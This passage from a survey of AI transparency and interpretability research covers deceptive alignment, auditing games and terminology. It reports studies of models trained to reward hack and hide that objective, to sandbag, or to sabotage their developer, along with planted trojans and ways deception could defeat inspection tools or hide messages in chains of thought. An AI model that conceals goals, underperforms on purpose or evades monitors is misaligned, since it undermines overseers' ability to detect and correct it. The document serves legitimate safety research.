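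To show what transparency could add, Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. If the aliens test only behaviour, they may conclude that their humans will faithfully solve any problem. If they also looked inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

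He also argued that such inspection might be feasible for malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad rather than simply blundering. Training makes part of a network intelligent only by exercising it on the training data, so a competent act of sabotage must use machinery that also runs then. In some sense, the model must already be checking during training whether the conditions for sabotage hold. If so, inspectors can study what the model does on the data they have, without having to imagine every possible input.

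The hallway light example supports about half of Christiano's argument, which narrows down where to look but doesn't show that inspectors will recognise what they find. When both switches jam at 0.5, the first network wrongly turns the light on, with p at 1 and q at 0. Its activations are exactly the same when one switch is up, so the ordinary tests had already used every part of the network involved in the failure. But somebody who watched p and q during those tests would see this pattern only when one switch was up, and might well conclude that the pattern means just that. To foresee the failure, they would have to realise that p adds up the positions of the switches. This failure is only a blunder, but a model that plans could present the same difficulty, since the machinery that plans a user's holiday might also plan an escape.

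Shah at first took the argument to assume that a trained model can't behave intelligently outside its training data. Christiano replied that he claimed only that the intelligent parts must do something during training, and Shah accepted this. Shah also objected that nobody can guarantee the tools will reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. He concluded that transparency adds safety but doesn't guarantee it.

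If developers had any doubts about their methods and a transparency tool revealed one potential catastrophe, Christiano wanted them to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of fixing that one fault and carrying on. He also thought that understanding a model deeply probably requires being much smarter than it is. He hoped that people assisted by AI systems could stay ahead of the models they were inspecting.

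### Four uses for better tools

Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists four uses that Olah saw for transparency research, in his order of importance.

1. Auditing. Before releasing a model, developers examine it with every tool they have. If it has learned something dangerous, they discard it and train another. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher alters a network and another has to diagnose the change. The altered network might label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. The second researcher can use interpretability tools but can't look at the network's mistakes.
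2. Deliberate design. Engineers who understood why their models worked could rely less on trial and error. Olah also hoped that ignorance would begin to look alarming. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood don't notice that nobody has calculated the load.
3. Feedback on process. Trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. The danger is that the model learns to look right to the tool.
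4. Microscopes. People could train a model only to make predictions, look inside to find out what it had learned about the world, and take any actions themselves. A microscope version of Google Translate would show people what it had learned about languages instead of translating for them. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI systems that act for themselves.

All these uses require tools that keep working as models improve. Olah expected interpretation to become easier for a while, because weak models lack the capacity to represent concepts cleanly. He had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He thought that beyond roughly human level, the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. Zimmermann and colleagues later tested vision models and found that people could interpret larger ones no more easily than smaller ones, which is evidence against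 his prediction that interpretation would become easier.

Olah accepted that better understanding would probably also speed up the development of more capable AI, but he was willing to bet that the benefits would be greater.

### Proposals that relied on future tools

By May 2020, transparency had become a standard part of plans for safe advanced AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared the leading proposals, and all 11 needed some way to see inside a model. Three had "transparency tools" in their names. Five used relaxed adversarial training, which trains a model to lower an overseer's estimate of the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe. Of the other three, one had an overseer inspect the model at intervals during training, and another was Olah's microscope. The last confined a model to science and mathematics and used transparency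 tools to check that its computation stayed within those subjects.

The transparency tools that these proposals relied on did not exist. Hubinger's survey introduced them by citing the Circuits thread, which had begun two months earlier and explained parts of an image classifier. The proposals, however, called for finding deception in systems that might be as intelligent as people. Hubinger repeatedly concluded that success would depend on which tools were available, so his survey is best read as a list of requirements for those tools.

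The simplest proposal was to train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspect the trained agent. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that inspection would catch a model that had learned the wrong goal. For instance, a cleaning robot might learn to hide dirt instead of removing it, because both earned the same reward in training. Such a model would not be concealing its goal from inspectors, so a good enough tool should reveal it.

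Hubinger thought inspection was unlikely to catch deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned model has a reason to defeat the inspection, and it may be very hard to build tools that withstand such an effort. He therefore wanted checks during training, to prevent deception from developing. An overseer could enforce a simpler condition that rules out deception, rather than search for deception itself. His main candidate was myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would say, and ignores the answer's later consequences.

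In the proposal based on debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and each can win by exposing deceptive thinking in the other. The copies would seem to need examples of deceptive models to learn to do this, which the developers are trying not to create.

The microscope proposal's safety depends on the model only predicting and never searching for the best way to achieve something. That distinction is hard to define, because a model that can predict the best move for a chess player must, in some sense, search for good moves. Someone would have to define the distinction before a transparency tool could check for it.

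### Understanding a part and checking the whole

Two years later Hubinger described the missing tools more exactly in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Best-case transparency means picking a part of a model and understanding it, for example by working out what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the entire model, such as whether it contains any plan to deceive people. Understanding 99% of a model might be a great success by the best-case standard, but it wouldn't answer the worst-case question, because such a plan could be in the other 1% or in how the understood parts interact.

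He also asked whether a tool would stay accurate if developers used its output to train the model it inspects. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers penalize the model whenever the tool reports this. If the tool is "robust to training", the model really stops caring about gold coins. Otherwise, the model may care as much as before while the tool reports that it doesn't.

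Hubinger combined these distinctions with a third, between models that are deceptively aligned and models that are not, and arranged the results in eight levels of difficulty. In 2022 he saw real progress on understanding chosen parts of finished models. He also saw some progress on understanding how those parts develop in training, with the sudden appearance of induction heads as the best example. He considered worst-case work rare and progress on tools that are robust to training "essentially nonexistent", even for single parts.

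He cared most about the sixth level, where tools can answer worst-case questions about non-deceptive models and remain accurate under training. He wrote that solving alignment would then be solidly within reach. To prevent deception, he argued, developers could use these tools from the start of training to keep a model from developing something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. This works only if deception does require the thing they keep out.

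If a tool handles only non-deceptive models and developers use it just to inspect a finished model, they can trust the result only if the model isn't deceptive, which the tool can't determine. Hubinger thought that a deceptive model would be harder for the tools to handle than the training process, which moves in small steps that people might learn to follow. The model could use simple strategies, such as rarely thinking about deception, without knowing which tools people planned to use.

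Hubinger recommended auditing games as a way to make progress on worst-case questions. Researchers who explore a network freely can write about whatever they happen to understand. In an auditing game, someone else has chosen the fault they must find, so an explanation of the wrong part doesn't count, however good it is.

### Planted faults in image classifiers

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether pictures of a network's internals look different when something is wrong with it. They used 12 normal copies of ResNet-50, trained the same way from different random starting points, and 24 abnormal ones. They tested four kinds of saliency map and "caricatures", which are images constructed to excite a layer in the same way as a given photograph.

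Some difference between pictures is normal, because even the 12 ordinary networks don't produce identical ones. The researchers therefore scored a suspect network's picture z by

A = (average of d(z, zᵢ)) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ))

where the zᵢ are the normal networks' pictures for the same photograph and d is a measure of visual difference. If the normal pictures differ from each other by 0.2 on average and the suspect's differs from them by 0.3, the score is 1.5. A method detected a fault if the suspect's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

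The table shows how many networks each method detected. The obvious faults came from unusual training, such as adding heavy noise to the pictures, and most of these faults clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. A network with a hidden trigger works normally until a particular pattern appears in the picture. The misleading cue was a category number printed in the corner of some training pictures.

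| Fault | Networks | Guided Backprop | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Hidden trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Misleading cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One category missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods were most dependable on the obvious faults, most of which an ordinary accuracy test would also have exposed. No method detected the faults in more than half of the other 14 networks. Guided Backprop, which had failed the randomisation test, found six, while Grad-CAM, which had passed, found four. The numbers are small, but they suggest that passing the randomisation test is little indication of whether a method can find a fault.

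Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the pictures could identify the inputs on which a faulty network behaves abnormally. For hidden triggers, all four saliency methods did so almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 94% or more. Integrated gradients had detected only one of the same six networks in the detection test, which used ordinary photographs without the trigger. Once the trigger was in the photograph, the map changed visibly. An auditor who already had such a photograph would have little trouble, but finding one is most of the work of an audit. For the remaining faults, many results were close to guessing.

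Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether transparency tools helped people find faults in a network. They planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50, each linking a trigger to a particular wrong answer. To do this, they altered or relabelled a small share of the training pictures, about one in 3,000 for most triggers. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were real objects in the photographs, such as a fork that could make the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82–100% of test pictures and the objects on 31–43%.

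The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods a large advantage by running them on pictures that contained a trigger patch, then compared each map with the patch's true position. Most methods did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector. Denain and Steinhardt describe this result a little more generously in a later version of their paper, noting that most methods located the patch approximately.

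Nine other methods had to work without any picture of the trigger, by constructing or searching for images that push the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues showed these images to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each person saw images from one method, except in one group, which saw images from all nine.

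No single method let people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked in general for the style triggers. The standard technique from *Feature Visualization* (2017) was among the least successful. A newer version, which uses a small network to draw the image, was among the best when applied to the output neuron for the wrong answer. It was less effective when applied to internal neurons that strongly influence this output, partly because many of them responded to things unrelated to the trigger.

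The other leading methods came from research on attacking classifiers. Some use an image generator to search for patches that cause the chosen mistake, and others paste in natural pictures that have a similar effect. People did best overall when shown the images from all nine methods, though the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues took this as a reason to build a toolbox of methods instead of looking for a single best one.

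Even these modest scores probably overstate how well the methods would do in a real audit. Survey participants had only eight options to choose from, and the methods were given the wrong answer to investigate. A real auditor of this network would have to consider 1,000 categories without knowing which ones were affected. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural faults. They also acknowledge that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow basis for dismissing any method.

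### Auditing games with language models

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game for a language model. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This shows that such an audit can succeed, but not how much any one tool contributes. Measuring that would require many audits that differed only in the tool, and a team that has learned the objective can't repeat the audit.

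Another auditing game that year involved models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors could not identify these models from their inputs and outputs alone.

Researchers can have AI systems repeat an audit as often as they like, because each session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that audit models. One investigates open-ended questions about a model, one builds tests for particular behaviours, and one looks for worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations at once. The third found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Anthropic also used it to assess Claude 4, where it found behaviours that the company described in the system card, the safety report released with the model. This agent worked by talking to the models, so its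 success is not evidence for tools that look inside them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a much larger scale, using 56 models trained from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Four models had each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair was trained more strongly than the other against confessing.

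The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of an answer. Text completion has it continue a passage outside the chat format. In the "assisted" versions, another language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Petri automatically runs test conversations that the investigator can then read. Honesty steering adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's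 activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks at or changes internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Petri conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all ways of prompting the model. Without assistance, they did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the investigator used them badly. The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

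Tools that use a model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools that helped most on these models were a version of steering that pushes a model towards confessing and the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With the stronger training, internal tools made the investigator slightly worse than it was with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

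The internal tools had one of their few clear successes with models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one run out of 16 on the easiest type of model. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked the model about policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion. For the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. Assisted user sampling worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

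The investigator agent was partly at fault. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering misled the investigator by making models confess to faults they didn't have. A better investigator might get more from the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

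The researchers also point out that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. This should have helped the internal tools, which makes their results more disappointing. Still, the autoencoder tool showed features from only 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss a feature that becomes active only in a discussion of Russia. The results are strong evidence against expecting an agent to do better when given a list of features, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do by choosing the prompts.

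Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a future model with a real fault. Because every model had something to find, the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a problem in a harmless one.

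Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The audit identified all three saboteurs and raised no suspicion about the harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the result was probably not luck, but five models are too few to estimate how often the audit would fail.

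The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so Treutlein and colleagues draw a limited conclusion. They think the audit would notice if current Claude models were overtly trying to sabotage the company. In 2020, Hubinger had expected that tools could find faults like these, which the model does not work to hide. The AuditBench models are closer to the case he feared because they resist questioning, but researchers trained them to do so, to protect one particular secret. A deceptively aligned model would instead act on its own understanding of how people train and inspect it.

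## How changed vocabulary complicates comparison across years

Hubinger's 2020 survey of safety proposals called for "transparency tools". Most later research on such tools is called interpretability, and much of it is now labeled "mechanistic". To judge how far the tools have come, a reader has to compare studies that use different words for the same thing and sometimes use one word in several senses.

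### Definitions of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) defined transparency narrowly, in a way other researchers still use. He complained that researchers often called a model interpretable without explaining what they meant, and he sorted the ideas behind the word into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever else people can learn from a finished model, for instance from a saliency map or a verbal justification. These may be useful without revealing the mechanism.

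Lipton described transparency at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that training will reach a single solution. The first hallway network is simulatable because anyone can do its sums by hand, and decomposable because each of its parts has a plain meaning. But it lacks algorithmic transparency, because nobody can guarantee in advance that training a neural network on a new problem will work.

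Simple models aren't automatically transparent. Lipton pointed out that a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Similarly, according to a remark in the 2013 post for MIRI, some technically transparent systems are so complex that they might as well be black boxes. Readable parts of a model can also mislead. In a linear model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age or a weak immune system.

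By Lipton's definition, most of what safety researchers called transparency tools did not provide transparency, because saliency maps and constructed images are post-hoc explanations. He admitted that the boundary was not absolute, since some after-the-fact analysis tries to find out what a model's parameters do. Circuit research is a borderline case because it studies a finished model but looks for the mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* classes mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc because it comes after training, whereas Lipton used "post-hoc" mainly to describe the kind of question an explanation answers.

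Later papers have kept Lipton's three levels but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't imply this, and the hallway network is a counterexample. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also cites Lipton, but it defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the process from input to output, a definition the hallway network easily meets. Two researchers could therefore both follow "Lipton's framework" and disagree about whether this nine-number network is algorithmically transparent.

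Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, approached the subject through the needs of scientists. At the Large Hadron Collider, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Some physicists disliked the idea of handing this job to deep learning, because they could not reconstruct why it threw a collision away. Creel distinguished three things they might want to know:

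- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data.

Creel argued that no form of transparency guarantees another, so people can seek the one they need even where full transparency is impossible. Somebody may know that a program uses quicksort without understanding its code, or understand the code without knowing why it failed on one machine. Her scheme helps separate findings that mechanistic researchers often report together. An attribution graph describes how a model handled one prompt, which is close to run transparency. The account of induction heads describes a general procedure, which is closer to functional transparency. Because these findings offer different kinds of transparency, it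 makes little sense to ask which explains a larger share of a model.

Another ambiguity is that writers use "transparency" both for properties of AI systems and for what people are in a position to know, as Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Filan relies on the second use when he replies to his critic that only the developers would need to understand a network. In that sense, a network can be transparent to its developers but opaque to everyone else.

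### Four senses of "mechanistic"

"Mechanistic" is the newer word, but its meaning is no more settled. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses:

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that help to turn inputs into outputs.
- In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals qualifies.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word covers work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, many of whom came to the subject through concern about AI risk.
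- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The different senses of "mechanistic" give different answers in ordinary cases. A linear probe with no further experiment is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because it shows only a correlation. Elazar and colleagues deleted information from BERT's activations and measured the effect, so their experiments are mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. They are not mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense, because the researchers belonged to the older community that studied language models. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because the usual account doesn't explain how a model detects that it is reading a repeating pattern.

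Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the broadest sense of "mechanistic interpretability" largely to social incentives. They argue that students wanted to work in the field and funders wanted to pay for it, so researchers who had long done similar work began to use the name. If this explanation is right, a recent paper's use of the name is poor evidence of its method.

### From "transparency" to "white-box"

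The older label was giving way by 2022. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, has the older term in its title but is about "inner interpretability", meaning methods for understanding a network's internal structures and representations. It includes attribution to internal neurons but not attribution to inputs, so its scope would exclude the saliency maps in one of Christiano's 2018 examples of transparency work.

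An encyclopedia entry shows the same change. The EA Forum's *AI interpretability*, last edited in May 2022, takes its definition from a 2020 Alignment Forum entry called "Transparency / Interpretability (ML & AI)". The newer title omits "Transparency", but the entry still describes present systems as "typically not very transparent or interpretable".

"White-box" has since become another umbrella term. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a section of a catalogue of safety research up to about the end of 2025, has 202 listings in 14 categories. Only 33 are under "reverse engineering", the original aim of mechanistic interpretability, while 44 are under sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders. The compilers acknowledge that the section is not conceptually clean, and its category for lie detectors includes black-box ones. Strictly, "white-box" means only that researchers can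 see or change a model's weights and activations. They can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations without knowing why this works.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith revived the older term "transparency" in a broad sense. He divides the ways of understanding and controlling an AI system's motives into behavioural science, which leaves the system opaque, and transparency tools, which make it less so. Interpretability is one of three kinds of transparency tool. Another, "open agency", builds readable agents from components that may remain opaque. The third is a new paradigm that does not depend on machine learning, perhaps a return to software that people write and therefore understand from the start. Muehlhauser's 2013 advice to invest in transparent methods would belong in this third category, which Carlsmith considers by far the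 most speculative.

His usage seems the most helpful for discussing safety plans, because it groups methods that could serve the same purpose, whether or not they examine neurons. It is less helpful for comparing experiments, since it puts a saliency map, a chain of written reasoning and a hypothetical successor to neural networks under one heading.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it fits the old idea of transparency well, because it may show why a model acts as it does. But it doesn't fit either technical sense of "mechanistic", because a reader can do it without looking at the model's weights or activations.

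Chain of thought doesn't fit easily into Lipton's division either. He counted verbal explanations as post-hoc, but a chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model takes its earlier words as input as it continues. The text can therefore help cause the answer, but it can also play no part in how the model reaches it.

Carlsmith compares an agent of this kind to a company whose employees write memos about their plans. Outsiders can follow the company's thinking without understanding anyone's brain, as long as the memos actually guide its actions. He suggests testing this in an agent by changing its written reasoning and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Developers could also paraphrase the reasoning before the next step uses it, to help remove any message hidden in the wording.

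Carlsmith's two main worries about readable designs are feasibility and cost. Chains of thought are already often unfaithful, and a very capable system may be unable to do all its important thinking in terms that people understand. Even if it can, a system whose components share an unreadable memory could be faster or cheaper to build, and Carlsmith expects readable designs to carry a significant cost eventually. He still thinks the cost could be worth paying in some cases, for instance to get occasional help from an advanced system that people have good reason to trust.

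### Transparency as disclosure

Outside technical research, "transparency" usually refers to what organisations reveal. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a study of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, in which transparency was the most common principle. They argue that the concept should cover much more than explaining models, including trade secrets, how much ordinary users can understand, and the risk that people will misuse what a company discloses. The term "algorithmic transparency" has also broadened. They discuss a report on it that lists seven matters to address, only one of which is specifically about algorithms.

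Recent laws mostly use this sense. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue reports when they release new models, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to document general-purpose models. It also requires that organisations using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, which is closer to the older meaning. Disclosing information about a model and understanding its internals are independent, so a developer could meet all of California's requirements without knowing how its models work internally.

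A proposal connected with the policy scenario AI 2040 uses "transparency" in a very different sense from earlier research. Under "total research transparency", the public could see nearly all the algorithms, experiments and training runs at companies developing the most advanced AI. But to prevent theft, the models' weights and activations, which transparency researchers used to study, would go into an "opaque" database that no person could view directly. Outsiders could still continue their research by paying for computing time and having analyses run on the models, though access to experiments would not by itself explain how the models work.

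The proposal also gives a reason why disclosure might protect readable reasoning. Many researchers agree that being able to monitor a chain of thought is good for safety, but each company has an incentive to try reasoning that is not in words before a rival gains an advantage from it. If every company could see its rivals' research, none could keep such an advantage for long, and the incentive would weaken. This is plausible, but it depends on governments being able to enforce disclosure.

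### Searches that miss earlier work

The simplest mistake is to search for a label and treat the results as the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* counted publications in Web of Science, a large index of scientific literature:

| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

A search for the second phrase found three publications for 2022, the year Räuker and colleagues reviewed over 300 works on the insides of neural networks. The comparison is rough, because their survey covered many years and included neighbouring subjects such as training networks to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Even so, anyone searching only for that phrase would have missed nearly all of the relevant literature.

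*Unboxing the Black Box* gives several reasons for such gaps. Some researchers do closely related work without knowing the name, some methods got the name only later, and many of the field's results appeared on blogs and forums that the databases don't index. Searches can also return unrelated work. In PubMed, an index of medical research, a search for the same phrase returned mostly studies of mechanisms in medicine, including one on a type of brain tumour. "Transparency" would be an even worse search term, since in some sciences it means how well a material lets light through.

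A search for "transparency", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" could miss *Amnesic Probing*, the paper about deletions in BERT, because its title contains none of these words. Researchers can search more reliably by starting from the operation, such as deleting a direction or replacing an activation, trying the names that different communities have given it, and then following citations both backwards and forwards. Introductory guides are a poor substitute because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe found, popular ones often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

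The yearly counts are also an unreliable measure of growth. The number of publications that mention mechanistic interpretability rose almost eightfold in two years, while the number that mention explainable AI roughly doubled. Part of the faster rise must be real, but some probably reflects researchers renaming their work, or sending journals work they would once have posted on a forum.

### Old methods counted as new

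Activation patching shows how a method's origins can be forgotten. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a paper from the same year that introduced ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a language model, rather than to the 2020 work that Saphra and Wiegreffe identify as its source. The guide also classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME, which uses it, as not mechanistic. A reader who relied on the guide would date the method two years late and credit it to the wrong community.

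*Unboxing the Black Box* notes that probes also existed well before mechanistic interpretability and that researchers now often class them as a mechanistic method. A list of papers that used the label "mechanistic" when they were published would include a linear probe paper from 2025 but leave out Alain and Bengio's from 2016, even if both used the same method. Language researchers had noticed this by 2023, when one joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Another complained that Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering failed to engage with about five years of earlier research, which was a little harsh because they had cited some of it.

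Changed vocabulary can lead to misplaced credit, and people who think probes are new may also have to rediscover why probes need baselines and causal tests.

Mechanistic research did more than rename old methods. Earlier researchers had described single attention heads with predictable behaviour. Olsson and colleagues then explained how two heads in different layers work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are otherwise critical, accept that this went further. Whether a study is new depends on what its researchers did, to which part of a model, and what they could show as a result, not on what the method is called.

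### Scores with the same name

Numbers are especially easy to compare wrongly because they look the same whatever they measure. In LIME and integrated gradients, a "feature" is usually part of the input, such as a word or pixel, while in research on sparse autoencoders it is a direction in the model's activations. Suppose an older study reports that 10 features account for an answer and a newer one reports 300. The first study may have counted words in the prompt and the second may have counted internal directions, dozens of which might respond to a single word, so the higher count doesn't show that the second model is more complicated.

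"Faithfulness" is harder to compare across years because its meanings are close enough to seem interchangeable. For circuits, it commonly measures how much of the model's performance the circuit reproduces. If the whole model favours the right word by 4 points, a model with everything removed by 0, and the circuit alone by 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. This is closer to what researchers called fidelity when they extracted rules from networks. For explanations in general, faithfulness means that the explanation matches how the model reaches its answer, rather than just sounding plausible. Some researchers have treated this as part of the definition of an explanation, so that an unfaithful account would not count as one. For a chain of thought, faithfulness means that the written reasoning drives the answer.

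A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without computing them the same way. This was true of many of Drori's circuits, so their high scores would have misled anyone who took them as evidence about the model's method. A faithfulness score of 90% for a circuit also does not mean that it is more trustworthy than a chain of thought that passes 70% of tests, because the two numbers have different units.

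"Attribution" can refer to inputs, internal components or training examples. In the white-box catalogue, the only category with the word in its name is data attribution, which is about training examples. The randomisation test examined saliency maps of pixels, so it is not evidence for or against influence functions, which are a data attribution method. A reader who knows "attribution" from saliency maps might mistakenly think the test discredited data attribution too.

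### A table of old and current terms

The following table gives the nearest current equivalent for the main older terms. Very few pairs match exactly.

| Older term | Nearest current term | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency tool | Interpretability tool, white-box tool | Partial: Carlsmith's transparency tools also include readable reasoning |
| Transparency via architecture | Intrinsically interpretable model | Close: weight-sparse transformers are a recent example |
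| Transparency via inspection | Post-hoc interpretability | Close if "post-hoc" means after training; partial in Lipton's sense |
| Rule extraction | Surrogate model, transcoder | Partial: TREPAN imitates a whole network, a transcoder one layer's computation |
| Saliency map | Input attribution | Close |
| Feature (an input variable) | Input, token or pixel | Close; "feature" now often means an internal direction |
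| Feature visualisation | Feature visualisation, automated labelling | Partial: labels usually come from real examples |
| Concept activation vector | Probe direction, steering vector | Partial: the direction may be similar but its use differs |
| Interchange intervention | Activation patching | Close |
| Influence function | Data attribution | Partial: it is one method among several |
| Fidelity of a surrogate | Faithfulness of a circuit | Partial: both compare outputs, but by different formulas |
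| Algorithmic transparency | No single equivalent | Depends on whether it refers to training, the finished model or disclosure |
| Transparency in current law | Disclosure, documentation | Not equivalent to the older safety term |

### Comparing three uses of a direction

Concept activation vectors, steering directions and deployment probes are a useful test case because all three can represent a concept as a direction in a model's activations. Kim and colleagues first posted their method in 2017 and published it at a conference in 2018. Zou and colleagues described their reading and steering vectors in 2023, and Kramár and colleagues described their probes for Gemini in 2026. The table compares what the researchers did with these methods.

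| | Concept vector (2018) | Steering direction (2023) | Deployment probe (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object explained | Whether a concept such as stripes affects a classifier's score | Whether a concept such as truthfulness is present in a model's state, and what adding it does | Whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack |
| Access needed | Activations and gradients | Activations, with the ability to change them | Activations only |
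| Claim | Effect of a tiny change, estimated from a gradient | Correlational for reading, causal for steering | Correlational |
| Control used | Many batches of random photographs; networks with a known answer | Several sets of examples; asking the model directly | A language model that reads the request; long, harmless and disguised prompts |
| Coverage | Concepts for which people have example pictures | Concepts for which people can write contrasting examples | One kind of misuse, in the forms tested |

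The most important difference is in the first row. Kim and colleagues wanted to explain a classifier, whereas the Gemini probe uses the model's activations to classify what a user has written. The probe can do this well without revealing how Gemini works, so it is a white-box method with little transparency in the older sense. That isn't a fault, since the probe is meant to catch attacks.

The hallway light example shows why success in one of these uses doesn't guarantee success in another. The second network outputs p + q. We consider the direction v = (1, −1) and write h for the pair of activations.

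1. Used as a probe, the direction gives h · v, which is 1 when only a is up and −1 when only b is up. It distinguishes the two cases perfectly.
2. Used as a concept vector, it gives the gradient of the output multiplied by v. The gradient is (1, 1), so the result is 1 − 1 = 0, and the concept has no effect on the light.
3. Used for steering, it changes the activations from h to h + v. When only b is up, this turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), the state for only a being up. The output stays at 1.

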